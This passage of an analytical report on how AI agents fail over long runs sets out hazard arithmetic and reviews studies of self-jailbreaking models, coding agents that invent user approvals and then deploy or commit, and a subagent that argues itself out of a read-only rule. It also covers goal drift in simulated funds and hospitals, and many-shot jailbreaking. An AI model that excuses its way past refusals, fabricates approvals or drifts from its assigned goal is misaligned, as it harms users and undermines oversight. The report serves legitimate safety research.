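Premise 2 matters because a small chance of failure at each step can become a large chance over a long run. The hazard rate is the chance that a failure begins at a given step, given that none has begun earlier. If the hazard is a constant *h*, the chance of at least one failure in *n* steps is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*n*.

| Hazard per step | 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
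|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9.5% | 63% | over 99.9% |
| 0.0001 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.00001 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

If the storage agent has a hazard of 0.001 per step and a tester runs it ten times for 100 steps each, there is a 37% chance that the tester sees no failure, even though 63% of 1,000-step jobs will go wrong. With a hazard of 0.00001, only about 1% of 1,000-step jobs go wrong, so someone who watches a single job will almost certainly see no failure. A company that runs 10,000 such jobs should expect about 100 failures.

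A thousand steps don't give a thousand separate chances to trigger bad behaviour, because the context at step 401 is nearly identical to the context at step 400. If the agent was safe at step 400, it's probably still safe after one more folder listing. A long run may therefore test a model far fewer times than the number of steps suggests. But a context that does induce bad behaviour will also be nearly the same at the next step, so the agent may stay in it for a long time.

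The table also assumes premise 3, that the hazard is above zero. Nonsense strings won't turn up in an ordinary clean-up, but other jailbreaks give the model a reason to do what it would otherwise refuse, and work gives it reasons too. The storage agent will spend much of its time on folders that are hard to classify, and it may reach a point where it can't finish the job without breaking the rule. If inducing inputs cluster around such situations, an agent will meet them far more often than it would in randomly chosen text. That is plausible, but measuring the effect requires experiments and records of real use.

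### When the hazard changes

The hazard may also fall as a run continues. If the hazard at step *t* is 1/(*t* + 1), the share of runs still safe after *n* steps is 1/(*n* + 1), so 99.9% of runs have failed after 1,000 steps, and in the limit failure is certain. If the hazard is instead 1/(*t* + 1)², the share still safe after *n* steps is (*n* + 2)/(2*n* + 2), which approaches one half, so half of the runs never fail. A falling hazard therefore lets some runs stay safe for ever only if it falls fast enough.

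Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved the general version in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, alongside an experiment on limits that users had set many turns earlier. Their proof counts opportunities to break a rule instead of steps. Suppose that at opportunity *k*, any run that is still clean has a chance of at least ε_*k* of breaking the rule. If the sum ε_1 + ε_2 + ε_3 + … is infinite, the run will eventually break the rule with probability 1. This is because the chance of staying clean through *n* opportunities is at most (1 − ε_1)(1 − ε_2)…(1 − ε_*n*). Since 1 − *x* is never more than e^(−*x*), this product is at most e^(−(ε_1 + ε_2 + … + ε_*n*)), which goes to zero as the sum grows without limit.

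The proof holds even if the steps are dependent, so the overlap between successive contexts is no objection to it. But the hazard must never fall below a fixed floor above zero, whatever has happened in the run so far. Shen and colleagues stress that a hazard above zero at every opportunity isn't enough. If the hazard is 1/2 at the first opportunity, 1/4 at the next, then 1/8 and so on, about 29% of runs never fail. The hazard can also drop to zero, for example if the company locks the customers' folders halfway through the job.

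The chance of failure over a job depends on how many steps give the agent an opportunity to fail. If only 40 of the storage agent's 1,000 steps involve a decision about deleting something, a hazard of 0.001 at each of those 40 gives a 4% chance of failure. The same hazard at all 1,000 steps gives 63%.

"Certain in the limit" can also mislead when failure becomes likely only after a very long time. If the hazard at step *t* is 0.001/*t*, its sum over an endless run is infinite, so the theorem applies and the agent will certainly fail eventually. But only about 1.4% of runs will have failed after a million steps. For an agent with a two-day job, the total hazard over those two days matters much more than whether the infinite sum diverges.

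In the Waluigi example, the chatbot's memory determines which case of the theorem applies. With a complete memory, its hazard roughly halves with each polite reply, and a conversation that survives the early steps will almost certainly stay safe. With a memory of ten replies, the hazard never falls below about 1 in 2,050, and every conversation eventually goes bad. The characters and the starting odds are the same in both cases. A company can't set a model's hazard curve directly, but it does choose what the scaffold lets the model remember.

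There is little data on the shape of the curve for real agents. Akkil and colleagues ran five simulated towns for 15 days, each with ten agents under the same rules, and counted the punches, thefts and acts of arson. In the town where Google's Gemini 3 Flash drove every agent, the total rose in a nearly straight line, as it would if the rate of offending were constant. In a town that mixed four companies' models, the total rose quickly and then flattened. This looks like a falling hazard, and Akkil and colleagues suggest that the agents may have begun to restrain one another. But seven of the ten agents in that town were dead by the end, so there may just have been fewer agents left to offend. The town that ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had no such offences.

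These were towns in a game, and the counts include repeat offences, so they aren't strictly hazard rates. Still, the counts make it hard to believe that one curve describes every model.

### Recovery

The hazard arithmetic treats failure as something that happens once and ends the matter. An agent can also go wrong for a while and then correct itself. The simplest way to represent this is with a good state and a bad state. At each step, an agent in the good state has some chance of entering the bad one, and an agent in the bad state has some chance of recovering. Over a long time, the share of steps spent in the bad state is

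entry / (entry + recovery).

With an entry rate of 0.001 and a recovery rate of 0.1, the long-run share of time spent in the bad state is 0.001/0.101, or about 1%. Such an agent goes wrong about once every thousand steps and recovers after about ten. If the recovery rate is also 0.001, the share is 50%, and each bad spell lasts a thousand steps on average. A run that starts in the good state takes time to approach that share. Over its first 1,000 steps, it spends about 28% of its time in the bad state, and at the end of them it has a 43% chance of being there.

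Nardo's conjecture amounts to claiming that the recovery rate is close to zero. If it were exactly zero, every run that entered the bad state would stay there, and the one-way arithmetic would be right. A real agent could recover if the model notices a contradiction, a tool rejects a command, or a compaction happens to drop the sentence that caused the trouble. Compaction can therefore help or harm, depending on what it drops.

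Recovery limits the time an agent spends misbehaving better than it limits the damage, because it doesn't undo harm already done. Suppose the storage agent has a 2% chance of deleting a customer's folder at each step in the bad state. With the fast recovery rate of 0.1, about 17% of bad spells and 15% of 1,000-step jobs include a deletion. With the slow rate of 0.001, about 95% of spells and 60% of jobs do. Slowing recovery by a factor of a hundred therefore makes a deletion during a job only about four times as likely.

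For milder failures, the share of time the agent spends in the bad state is the better measure. If that state only makes its progress reports too optimistic, spending 1% of the time there is a small nuisance, but spending half the time there makes the agent useless.

### How regular is regular enough?

Under premise 4, a behaviour is a disposition if normal operation regularly triggers it. Someone could object that this is too broad. Any clerk will misplace a file over a long enough career, but we don't say that all clerks are disposed to misplace files. If any hazard above zero were enough for a disposition, everything would be disposed to do everything it could do.

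The word "regularly" is there to prevent this. On the previous section's account, the strength of a disposition is the chance of misbehaviour averaged over the contexts the agent actually meets. A longer run can raise that average by adding contexts in which the chance is high. So the same model may have a strong disposition to delete customer files during two-day jobs and a negligible one during ten-minute jobs, just as a driver may be safe on short trips and dangerous after fourteen hours at the wheel.

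The same risk can be reported per step, per job or across many jobs. A hazard of 0.00001 per step is a 1% failure rate per 1,000-step job and about 100 failures per 10,000 jobs, and a company that wants to reassure its customers will be tempted to report the smallest number. For an irreversible harm such as deletion, the rate per job seems the fairest, because customers care whether their files survive the job, however many harmless steps came first. A company that runs 10,000 jobs a year also needs the yearly figure.

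The rate also depends on the agent's surroundings. Akkil and colleagues found that agents running on xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast broke the explicit rules in 4.6% of their actions when every agent in the town ran on that model, and in 0.4% when the town also included agents running on other companies' models. Only three agents in the mixed town ran on Grok, so the size of the drop is uncertain. Akkil and colleagues conclude that safety analysts should study the deployed system, including the other agents and the environment, rather than rely on tests of the model alone. If they are right, premise 4 applies to the whole system.

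### What someone would have to measure

Whether premise 3 is true, and whether it matters, depends on how often agents enter a bad state, how quickly they recover, how much harm they do in the meantime and whether many runs go wrong together.

The entry rate has to be measured in ordinary work, without a tester's prefill, and in the late parts of runs as well as the early ones. If the hazard is constant, it takes about 300,000 steps without a failure to be 95% confident that it is below 0.00001 per step. Pooled records can also make runs appear to get safer over time. If one run in a hundred begins with a misleading file and fails within a few hundred steps, the pooled failure rate will fall as those runs drop out, although no individual run has become safer.

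To measure recovery, testers have to let a run continue after the first lapse, preferably in a copy of the environment where deletions don't matter. If they stop at the first broken rule, they can't distinguish an agent that corrects itself in ten steps from one that never does. Severity depends on the tools and permissions as much as on the model. The same lapses do little harm if the storage service keeps deleted folders for a month, and a great deal if it doesn't.

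Dependence between runs is the easiest of these to overlook, because it doesn't change the average number of failures. If each of 10,000 jobs a year has a separate 1% chance of failing, the company will almost always see between 70 and 130 failures, and it can plan for them. Now suppose all the jobs share a model, an instruction for writing summaries and a set of notes, and there is a 1% chance each year that an update to one of these makes every job fail. The company still expects 100 failures a year on average, but it will see none in 99 years out of 100 and lose every customer's files in the other.

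## Excuses and instructions a model writes for itself

Testers can most easily check whether ordinary work produces inputs that induce jailbreak-like behavior by looking at text the model writes itself, because they can watch the text appear and see what the model does next. Two research groups have done this with reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Users of coding agents have also reported cases where an agent writes itself an instruction and then treats it as the user's.

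### Nine models that talked themselves into it

In *Self-Jailbreaking*, Yong and Bach (2026) use the title term for a reasoning model that reasons its way past its refusal training and helps with a harmful request, although the user has not tried to trick it. They tested nine models that anyone can download. Each had refused nearly all harmful requests before developers trained it to reason better, mostly about maths, science or code.

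| Reasoning model | Size (billions of weights) | Starting model | Further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (three sizes) | 7, 14, 32 | Qwen2.5 | 1,000 worked science problems and puzzles |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled (two models) | 7, 8 | Qwen, Llama 3.1 | Worked examples |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | 3.8 | Phi-4-mini | Worked examples, then trial and error with rewards |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3 | 0.6 | Qwen3 | Microsoft's code-reasoning data |
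| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning | 1.5 | Qwen2.5, through a DeepSeek distilled model | Trial and error with rewards |
| UniReason-Qwen3 | 14 | Qwen3 | Trial and error with rewards, on 47,000 maths problems |

Yong and Bach gave each model the 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark, without a jailbreak, and set its reasoning to 500 tokens. Another language model scored the answers from 1 (no help) to 5, and Yong and Bach counted anything above 1 as harmful. The models gave harmful answers to fewer than 5% of the requests before the extra training and to between 60% and 95% after it.

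Models sometimes make up the same kinds of excuse for answering harmful requests that jailbreakers give them. When asked for a plan to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, the smallest s1.1 model first noted that this was a serious crime. It then suggested that the user might be a security professional testing the shop's defences, though nothing in the request indicated this, and gave an outline. In other cases, models supposed that the question was hypothetical or meant for a story, that the law might be different in the user's country, or that helping could do some good.

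The models could still recognize harmful requests. In more than 85% of the cases with an excuse, the model also wrote in its reasoning that the request was harmful or illegal. When Yong and Bach asked three of the models to classify the requests as safe or unsafe, the models got 95% to 99% right. s1.1 also hadn't copied the excuses from its extra training, since phrases such as "maybe the user" and "hypothetical" didn't appear in that data.

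But excuses explain only part of the rise. Yong and Bach used GPT-5 to search the models' reasoning for excuses, after checking its reliability against 250 chains they had labelled by hand. It found excuses behind 20% to 60% of the harmful answers, depending on the model, and found none behind the rest.

### What an excuse changes inside the model

Yong and Bach also looked at the smallest s1.1 model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers at each token. They found one direction in which the numbers shift when the model complies instead of refusing, and another in which they shift when it judges a request harmful. They could then score each sentence of reasoning by how far it shifted the numbers in either direction.

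One experiment took 102 chains that contained an excuse, stopped each at the excuse and had the model rewrite that sentence until it was no longer an excuse. The text before the sentence was identical in both versions. On average, the excuse raised the compliance score by 3.1 and lowered the harmfulness score by 2.9. The replacement sentences changed the scores by −0.2 and 0.1, respectively, which is within the margin of error.

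This is good evidence that the excuses have an effect. But it compares internal scores, so it doesn't show how many harmful answers would have been refusals without the excuse. In another experiment, Yong and Bach pushed the model's activity back towards "harmful" just after an excuse. The model then refused more often, and stronger pushes produced more refusals.

The excuses also get past the refusals of models that didn't write them. Yong and Bach showed this by adding excuses from the s1.1 model to the harmful requests and giving the result to models that normally refuse, including the Qwen model that s1.1 started from and models from the Gemma and Llama families. The same sentences would be considered a jailbreak if a user had typed them.

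However, the maths and science training had already made the s1.1 model more willing to comply before it wrote any excuse. In one measurement, taken at the last token of the request, before the model had written any reasoning, its compliance score was strongly positive, while the Qwen model's was strongly negative.

### Fifty examples

To repair the model, Yong and Bach added only 50 examples of safe reasoning to the 1,000 problems in s1.1's training data and trained it again from the same starting point. Each example shows a model recalling a usage policy, explaining why the request breaks it, and refusing. The rate of harmful answers fell from 80.2% to 4.9%, and the model did as well as before on maths and science tests. The same method lowered a Llama model's rate from 81.7% to 8.1%.

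It protected the model less well against deliberate jailbreak attempts. The rate was between 14% and 17% with three known jailbreak techniques, and 19.7% on WildJailbreak, a collection of requests that use many jailbreak tactics.

The retrained model still wrote excuses. About 37% of its safe answers had one in the reasoning, but the model refused anyway. Since about 95% of its answers were safe, roughly 35% of all its answers combined an excuse with a refusal. Even if all the harmful answers, the remaining 4.9%, followed an excuse, only about one excuse in eight would have led to a harmful answer. So the effect of an excuse depends heavily on the model that reads it, even when that model also wrote it.

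### Noticing the risk and answering anyway

Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, tested larger models, including DeepSeek-R1 itself, on 2,000 requests from WildJailbreak. They divided each chain of reasoning into three parts, in which the model notices a risk, analyses it and decides how to respond. They called an unsafe answer harm misidentification if the model hadn't noticed the risk, and self-jailbreak if it had noticed but then overrode its own judgement. Self-jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe answers they analysed, and for 93.7% of DeepSeek-R1's.

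In every model, more than 55% of the overrides were the type Mao and colleagues call "warning", in which the model decides it may answer if it adds a disclaimer. In another 37% to 41%, the model reinterpreted the user's purpose as innocent. In the remaining few per cent, contradictory conditions in the request confused the model, and it reasoned to a wrong conclusion.

These percentages can't be compared directly with Yong and Bach's 20% to 60%. Mao and colleagues divided the unsafe answers by whether the model had noticed the risk, while Yong and Bach looked for a sentence that made an excuse. Also, WildJailbreak tests resistance to jailbreaks, so some of the innocent purposes may have come from the user's wording rather than the model. In both studies, noticing a harm often wasn't enough to stop a model from causing it. A monitor that searches an agent's reasoning for signs that it recognised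 a risk might therefore find them in both safe and unsafe runs.

### The user asked for it

In both studies, the model wrote the excuse, but the harmful aim came from a user's request. Anthropic's alignment researchers make a similar distinction in their simulations of frontier models. They use "harmful compliance" for a model that follows a harmful request, and "agentic misalignment" for one that pursues its own motivation against the user's instructions. Self-jailbreaking falls under harmful compliance. A model that makes excuses for helping a thief might still follow the storage company's rule, because the company never asked for its customers' files to disappear.

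This objection is correct about what the studies measured, so none of their percentages can be used as the hazard rate for an agent with an honest user. The models also answered single questions and had no tools. But ordinary work can create the same kind of pressure as a harmful request, as when the storage agent can't finish its job without deleting a customer's folder. "These exports are probably copies" would then serve the same purpose as "maybe the user is a security professional", since both are guesses that remove the reason to refuse. Mentioning the deletion in the final report would correspond to the disclaimer.

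That is an analogy, and it takes cases with honest users to support it. There are some, but they are individual reports without rates.

### The agent that argued against its own rule

A developer gave a Claude Opus 4.8 subagent the dull job of reading the open issues in a code repository and reporting which were ready to work on. The developer stated several times in the prompt that the job was read-only. Before running any command, the subagent wrote an argument that the job was really a test, that someone had left the write tools within reach on purpose, and that a capable agent would see that it had outgrown the read-only rule. It wrote that it should therefore commit changes and push them to the repository. It styled the argument as an official system message and invented a test environment and a grader.

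The developer first checked whether somebody had planted the text, but found no copy in the repository, the agent's configuration files or the GitHub issues. The transcript records the passage as the model's own output. The subagent stopped after writing it. It called no tools and read no issues. The main agent, which also ran on Opus, took the passage for a prompt injection, discarded it and did the job itself. Nothing in the repository changed. If the subagent had tried to commit or push, the scaffold would have asked for confirmation.

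This is one person's account of one incident. A second attempt at the same job went normally, and the developer found nothing similar in more than forty other transcripts on the same machine. One in forty would be a poor estimate of how often this happens, because people whose agents never do it have no reason to write about it. Anthropic rated the model involved, Opus 4.8, better than Opus 4.7 on most of its alignment measures, although somewhat easier to hijack through prompt injection in several agent settings.

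The passage doesn't meet the definition of an inducing input, because it induced nothing. But the case shows that a model can write something very like a jailbreak during honest work, with no harmful request to excuse. The developer guesses that the cause was a contradiction in the set-up. The prompt forbade changes, but the scaffold gave the subagent hundreds of tools that could make them. A model trained on a lot of writing about AI tests may resolve the conflict by deciding that the rule is the test. The developer responded by removing the write tools from subagents that don't need them, which works whatever the cause.

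### Approvals that nobody gave

In other reports from 2026, the agent did act on what it had written. Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes asking the agent to preview an article and list its five worst errors. It listed them correctly, then wrote "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy", and published the article with the errors in it. When Dwyer asked why, the agent insisted that he had written the message. He had switched off the scaffold's permission checks, so the agent could publish without his approval. The harm was small, and the agent fixed the errors and published again.

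In *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, Young reports that the agent wrote messages labelled as coming from a human while it was monitoring training runs in a loop, with nobody typing. Some of these messages contained new instructions for the monitoring, which the agent then followed. Young saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. In another user's case from the same discussion, the agent finished some work and asked whether to commit the result. The next message was an automatic notice that a background task had finished. The agent then wrote "Yes, please commit", added a request to update its own instruction file, and had begun reading a file when the user interrupted. When told that the user hadn't typed the message, the agent agreed to disregard it.

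The notice probably matters because it arrived where the user's reply would normally have been, and the model may have filled in the reply it expected. Anthropic has since changed Claude Code so that these notices state that no human input has occurred. According to the release note, the change is meant to prevent the agent from acting on fabricated approvals, but the note gives no figure for how often this happened.

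It's less clear whether the fault lies with the model or the scaffold. Dwyer at first blamed the scaffold for labelling the agent's text as the user's. In a follow-up in *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026), he added that people had seen similar behaviour with other models and interfaces, often when a conversation was close to filling the context window. Staff at Cursor, which makes a coding tool, reported both kinds of fault in their own product in the forum thread *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript and treat it*. Their software sometimes told the model to continue when it had already finished, and the model sometimes copied the labels that mark a user's message into its own output. Together the two bugs kept the agent working and spending money.

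A mislabelled message misleads any model, but a correctly labelled one may do so too. Ye and colleagues found that models judge who is speaking mainly by how a passage sounds, so they can give a sentence worded like a user's reply the authority of a user, whatever its label. Anthropic's May 2025 system card (the safety report published with a model), in a passage Willison quoted, had already attributed some of the misbehaviour it described to too much deference to a "user" who was really a past instance of the model.

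An invented approval is worse than an excuse in one way. An excuse has to overcome the model's judgement about what is harmful, and safety training can strengthen that judgement, as the fifty examples did. But an agent that believes its user has approved may break a rule while trying to obey. Someone in the discussion Young started worried that inventing approvals could become a habit, because a model that can invent a user's permission to skip a test never has to choose between following instructions and cheating. Nobody there reported such a habit, and the invented messages they described look more like confusion than strategy.

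### Is reasoning an input or a behaviour?

A model writes each sentence of its reasoning as output and then reads it as input. Self-jailbreaking is something the model does if we count the sentence as output, and something that happens to the model if we count it as input.

On the input view, the excuse is part of the context and raises the chance of harm, as an attacker's text would. Yong and Bach's results support this, since the excuses worked on other models and swapping a single sentence changed the scores. The two also cite earlier work that found reasoning models become much safer when testers prevent them from reasoning at all.

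On the behaviour view, the input is the user's request, and the excuse is part of the model's response. Someone who takes money from the till while telling himself he will pay it back next week is stealing, and the thought is part of how he does it. The high compliance score before any reasoning supports this view. A model's written reasons can also be poor evidence of why it acted. In one case reported in TechRadar's *Anthropic detects strategic manipulation features in Claude Mythos*, the model gave a harmless reason, that it was keeping a record of file changes tidy, while Anthropic's tools for reading its internal activity picked up signals associated with concealment.

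The weighted sum that measures the strength of a disposition is compatible with both views. For each excuse, it multiplies how often the model writes the excuse by how likely harm is once the excuse is in the context.

Suppose a model writes an excuse in 30% of its answers, and harm follows 90% of the time when it does and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Users would then encounter harm in 34% of answers, but a tester who prefills an excuse would measure 90%, and one who blocks every excuse would measure 10%. The fifty safety examples seem to have mainly reduced the chance of harm after an excuse, because the retrained model still wrote plenty of excuses.

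Mao and colleagues found that the same distinction mattered when they designed a repair. In one version, they kept the model's original bad reasoning, added a passage that checks and corrects it, and trained the model to write only the correction and the final answer. An eight-billion-weight Qwen model trained this way gave harmful answers to 8.0% of the WildJailbreak requests, compared with 22.4% when they also trained it on the bad reasoning.

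A company may say that its agent misbehaves only when someone jailbreaks it. On the behaviour view, that claim is false if the model responds to ordinary work by making up excuses and acting on them. On the input view, it's true only if the model counts as jailbreaking itself. The repair also depends on the view. The company can have the scaffold detect and remove excuses if they are inputs. If they are behaviours, the developer should train the model to stop writing excuses or to stop believing them.

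For a single answer, the behaviour view seems better. The model's own weights produce the excuse in response to the request, so although the excuse causes the answer, it is no more an outside influence than the thief's thought is. In a long run, the input view becomes more useful, because an excuse written for one decision can affect later ones. For example, the storage agent could apply its guess about one folder of exports to folders it has never opened.

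How long an excuse lasts depends on the scaffold. Young points out that many reasoning models lose their earlier reasoning whenever the user sends a new message, but usually keep it between tool calls. Young also notes that Anthropic's more recent large models keep their reasoning by default even across messages. An excuse in a conversation may therefore disappear when the user sends the next message, but an agent that works for two days on one request receives no new messages, so its excuse can stay in the context until a compaction removes it or includes it in the summary.

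## Drift from the assigned goal in long runs

A model that writes an excuse or an invented approval may act on it for a few steps or for the rest of the run. If such effects add up, the agent drifts, moving further from its original goal or limits as the run continues.

Drift can be any of four different failures. Suppose that on the second afternoon the storage agent begins deleting the folders of former customers. Its goal may have changed to freeing as much disk space as possible, regardless of what the company wanted. It may still be trying to do what the company asked but have forgotten a limit. It may be imitating its own earlier steps, because it has deleted 300 folders in a row and the next one is a customer's. Or it may have lost coherence, so that its actions no longer serve any goal.

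These failures need different remedies, and a tester with a copy of the log could tell them apart, at least roughly.

| What went wrong | What would show it |
|---|---|
| Changed goal | The agent pursues the new goal in new kinds of situation, even after a reminder |
| Forgotten limit | A reminder of the rule stops the deletions |
| Imitation of earlier text | Replacing the earlier steps in the log stops the deletions |
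| Loss of coherence | Restarting from the same point produces a different mistake each time |

A changed goal and imitation of earlier actions are the hardest causes of drift to tell apart. An agent's weights stay fixed during a run, so it can acquire a new goal only through its context, which is mostly a record of its own actions.

### A fund manager under pressure

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put language models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The agent's goal, set in the system prompt (the standing instructions at the top of the context), is either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invests in. Each step is a quarter of a year, in which the agent sees new prices and uses tools to buy and sell shares. One group of companies suits the profit goal and another suits the emissions goal, so the agent's purchases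 show which goal it is following.

In some runs, the agent also receives news articles and emails that favour the other goal. An agent with the emissions goal might read that rival funds are earning more, or that pension funds are suffering from its low returns. No message tells it to change its goal. Once it starts buying the wrong shares, it also receives articles praising the fund's strategy.

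Other runs test whether an agent starts to treat a means as its goal. The system prompt tells the agent to pursue profit first, as a step towards the emissions goal, and to switch to that goal once the fund reaches a certain size. The agent has to check the fund's size and notice on its own when to switch.

Arike and colleagues scored drift by comparing each run with a plain run of the same model. If the agent puts 80% of its available money into the right shares in the plain run and 60% in the test run, its score is 0.2. A separate score covers shares that the agent should have sold but kept. Both scores range from 0 to 1.

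They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. When the system prompt only stated the goal, pressure produced drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93 for the profit goal and between 0.25 and 0.37 for the emissions goal. Nearly all of this drift disappeared when the prompt added that the assigned goal was the agent's "one and only goal" and that it should ignore the other. The most effective messages appealed to helpfulness, honesty or the avoidance of harm, so some of the drift may be what a conscientious employee would do after a complaint that the original instructions hadn't covered.

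The temporary goal caused more drift, even with the emphatic prompt. All the models drifted more after pursuing profit for longer. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 quarters, with no pressure from articles or emails. Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted only slightly after 64 quarters, or more than 90,000 tokens. In 240 runs it never bought the wrong shares, and its only lapse was failing to sell some it already held. The other models also tended to drift more by failing to act than by taking wrong actions.

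The GPT-4o mini result supports the worry about long runs better than the pressure tests do, because in those tests the experimenters wrote text designed to push the agent off course. When GPT-4o mini failed to switch back, the only obstacle was the record of work it had done as instructed.

At the end of the runs that combined a temporary goal with pressure, Arike and colleagues asked each agent what its goal was. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never named a wrong goal, but GPT-4o mini did in most runs. Those wrong answers are the experiment's best evidence of a changed goal, since the agent both acted on the new goal and described it as its own. The evidence is still weak, because a model could infer the answer from the long record of its own profit-seeking.

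### Does the agent copy itself?

To look for the cause of the drift, Arike and colleagues first replaced the profit-seeking part of the record with one message of the same length that repeated a single token. With one exception, the drift scores were much lower, so the distance between the system prompt and the later decisions doesn't seem to explain the drift on its own.

Arike and colleagues then kept the user's messages but replaced the agent's replies, tool calls and tool results with random strings. A model that copies the pattern of its earlier turns should go on writing nonsense. Scores rose with the number of nonsense turns, and they tended to be highest for the models that had drifted most in the original test. Most of these correlations weren't statistically significant, and Arike and colleagues call the result "only suggestive evidence". They still conclude that pattern-matching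 is the main cause of drift.

The test also gives the maximum drift score to an agent that writes nonsense, even if it buys no wrong shares. It therefore shows that models copy their record, but not that copying makes them pursue the other goal.

In the last variation, two models continued each other's runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet bought wrong shares for the first time when it took over from GPT-4o mini, and GPT-4o mini did better when it took over from Claude. These differences were mostly not significant either, and a large gap between the models remained whichever model's record they continued, so a model's weights matter as well as the record it inherits.

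Copying can also keep an agent on its assigned goal. Arike and colleagues suggest that agents with the emphatic prompt resisted pressure partly by repeating their own good early decisions. This fits the earlier odds example, in which a record of careful steps makes the next careful step more likely. But copying becomes a problem when the task requires the agent to change what it is doing.

### Taking over a drifting run

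Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, repeated the fund experiment with newer models, including GPT-5.1, GPT-5-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-235B. They tested the Claude and Gemini models with and without reasoning. Their score is, in effect, the fraction of the portfolio held in the wrong stocks at each moment, so it measures recovery as well as failure, because an agent that corrects itself returns to zero.

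Over 30 quarters of pressure, with the emphatic prompt, every model except the older GPT-4o mini showed zero or very nearly zero drift. Among the drift experiments, this is the clearest evidence against the worry that agents drift in long runs. But each model had only ten runs, and a model that drifts in one run out of five would still have an 11% chance of completing all ten without drifting.

Menon and colleagues then gave each newer model a run in which GPT-4o mini had drifted for 30 quarters, and had the model continue it for ten more. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning adopted the drift and generally made it worse. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning usually identified the right goal but didn't pursue it effectively. Only GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 consistently returned to that goal.

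In a harder version, GPT-4o mini pursued a temporary goal for 32 quarters and then continued for ten more before a newer model took over. Only GPT-5.1 consistently reached zero drift within ten quarters. Most of the others invested new money correctly but kept the old shares. Menon and colleagues count this as drift because the system prompt required the agent to use its whole budget, including what it had already invested. Keeping the old shares is a milder failure than pursuing the wrong goal.

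How a model handled conflicting instructions was a poor predictor of its resistance to drift. In a separate test, the system prompt set one goal and a user message set the opposite one. GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 followed the system prompt every time. Qwen3-235B came next, although it drifted easily. The Gemini models mostly followed the user, yet they did well in other tests of drift. A company can't rely on a short obedience test to predict what a model will do with a long and misleading record.

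The goal-reversal test comes closer to the situation that most concerns us than taking over another model's run, where the agent didn't write the misleading record. After a model had pursued profit for 15 quarters, Menon and colleagues changed the goal in its original system prompt to low emissions without notifying it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning and Qwen3-235B consistently kept pursuing profit. Claude with reasoning, the GPT models and the Gemini models switched to the new goal.

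The models that kept seeking profit gave more weight to their past behaviour than to their current instructions. But that behaviour had been correct at the time, and a scaffold like Codex would have appended the new instruction instead of rewriting the old one. An agent that sees an instruction to cut emissions followed by 15 quarters of unchallenged profit-seeking might also reasonably conclude that something is wrong with the instruction.

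Menon and colleagues ran similar tests in a simulated emergency room. The agent had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, while deaths in the queue and messages from the administration pushed it to treat the sickest first. They measured drift as the share of all possible patient pairs that were in the wrong order under the assigned rule. Most models recovered after taking over a drifting run, and only Qwen3-235B still drifted notably. Recovery may have been easier because sorting a queue is simpler than managing a fund.

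In this test, an agent that drifts treats the sickest patients first, which most people would prefer. The score measures departure from the assigned goal, whether or not the departure does harm. Resistance to drift can also be dangerous. Menon and colleagues point out that an agent that holds firmly to its goal may be harder to correct.

In these experiments, a bad record could mislead models that hadn't produced one themselves. In the weighted sum, *p(c)*, the chance of misbehaviour in a given context, was high for several models, but *w(c)*, the frequency of that context in their own runs, was too low for the context to appear in ten attempts. That frequency may be higher where a company has several models working on one job, because a single weak model can write the record for the others.

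### Bad examples in the context

Attackers were exploiting models' tendency to imitate patterns in their context before anyone measured it in agents. In many-shot jailbreaking, which researchers described in 2024, the attacker fills a long context with examples of harmful questions and helpful answers, and the model then answers a new harmful question. Ordinary work rarely produces a long list of answered requests for weapons or malware, so the method by itself gives little reason to worry that honest users will trigger the same effect.

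Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) later found, in *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, that even a harmless long context weakened refusals in several small or older models, by a lot in Llama 3.1 8B but only a little in Gemini 2.0 Flash. The requests were still harmful, so this doesn't show that a long context leads models to cause harm when the request is harmless.

A model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure code, can also begin to behave badly on unrelated subjects, an effect called emergent misalignment. In *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning*, Afonin, Andriianov and colleagues (2026) tested whether examples in the context could have the same effect without any training. They gave 11 models 16 examples of bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless advice on extreme sports, and then asked harmless questions on other subjects. In a second experiment, with nine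 of the models, the examples were only common false beliefs, such as that bulls hate the colour red. GPT-4o judged the answers.

| Model | Misaligned answers after harmful advice | After common false beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 21.4% | 24.2% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 12.5% | 15.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11.5% | not tested |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.9% | not tested |
| Grok 4 | 6.4% | 7.7% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 6.4% | 4.5% |
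| Kimi K2 Thinking | 1.6% | 3.8% |
| Qwen3 Max | 1.1% | 1.3% |
| Kimi K2 0905 | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Thinking | 0% | 3.4% |
| Qwen3 Next 80B Instruct | 0% | 0% |

Without any examples, the models gave only one answer that the judge marked as misaligned, Gemini 3 Pro's suggestion about keeping a neighbour off a lawn. With two false beliefs in the context, Gemini 3 Pro already gave some bad answers, such as advising someone who needed money quickly to gamble their savings at a casino.

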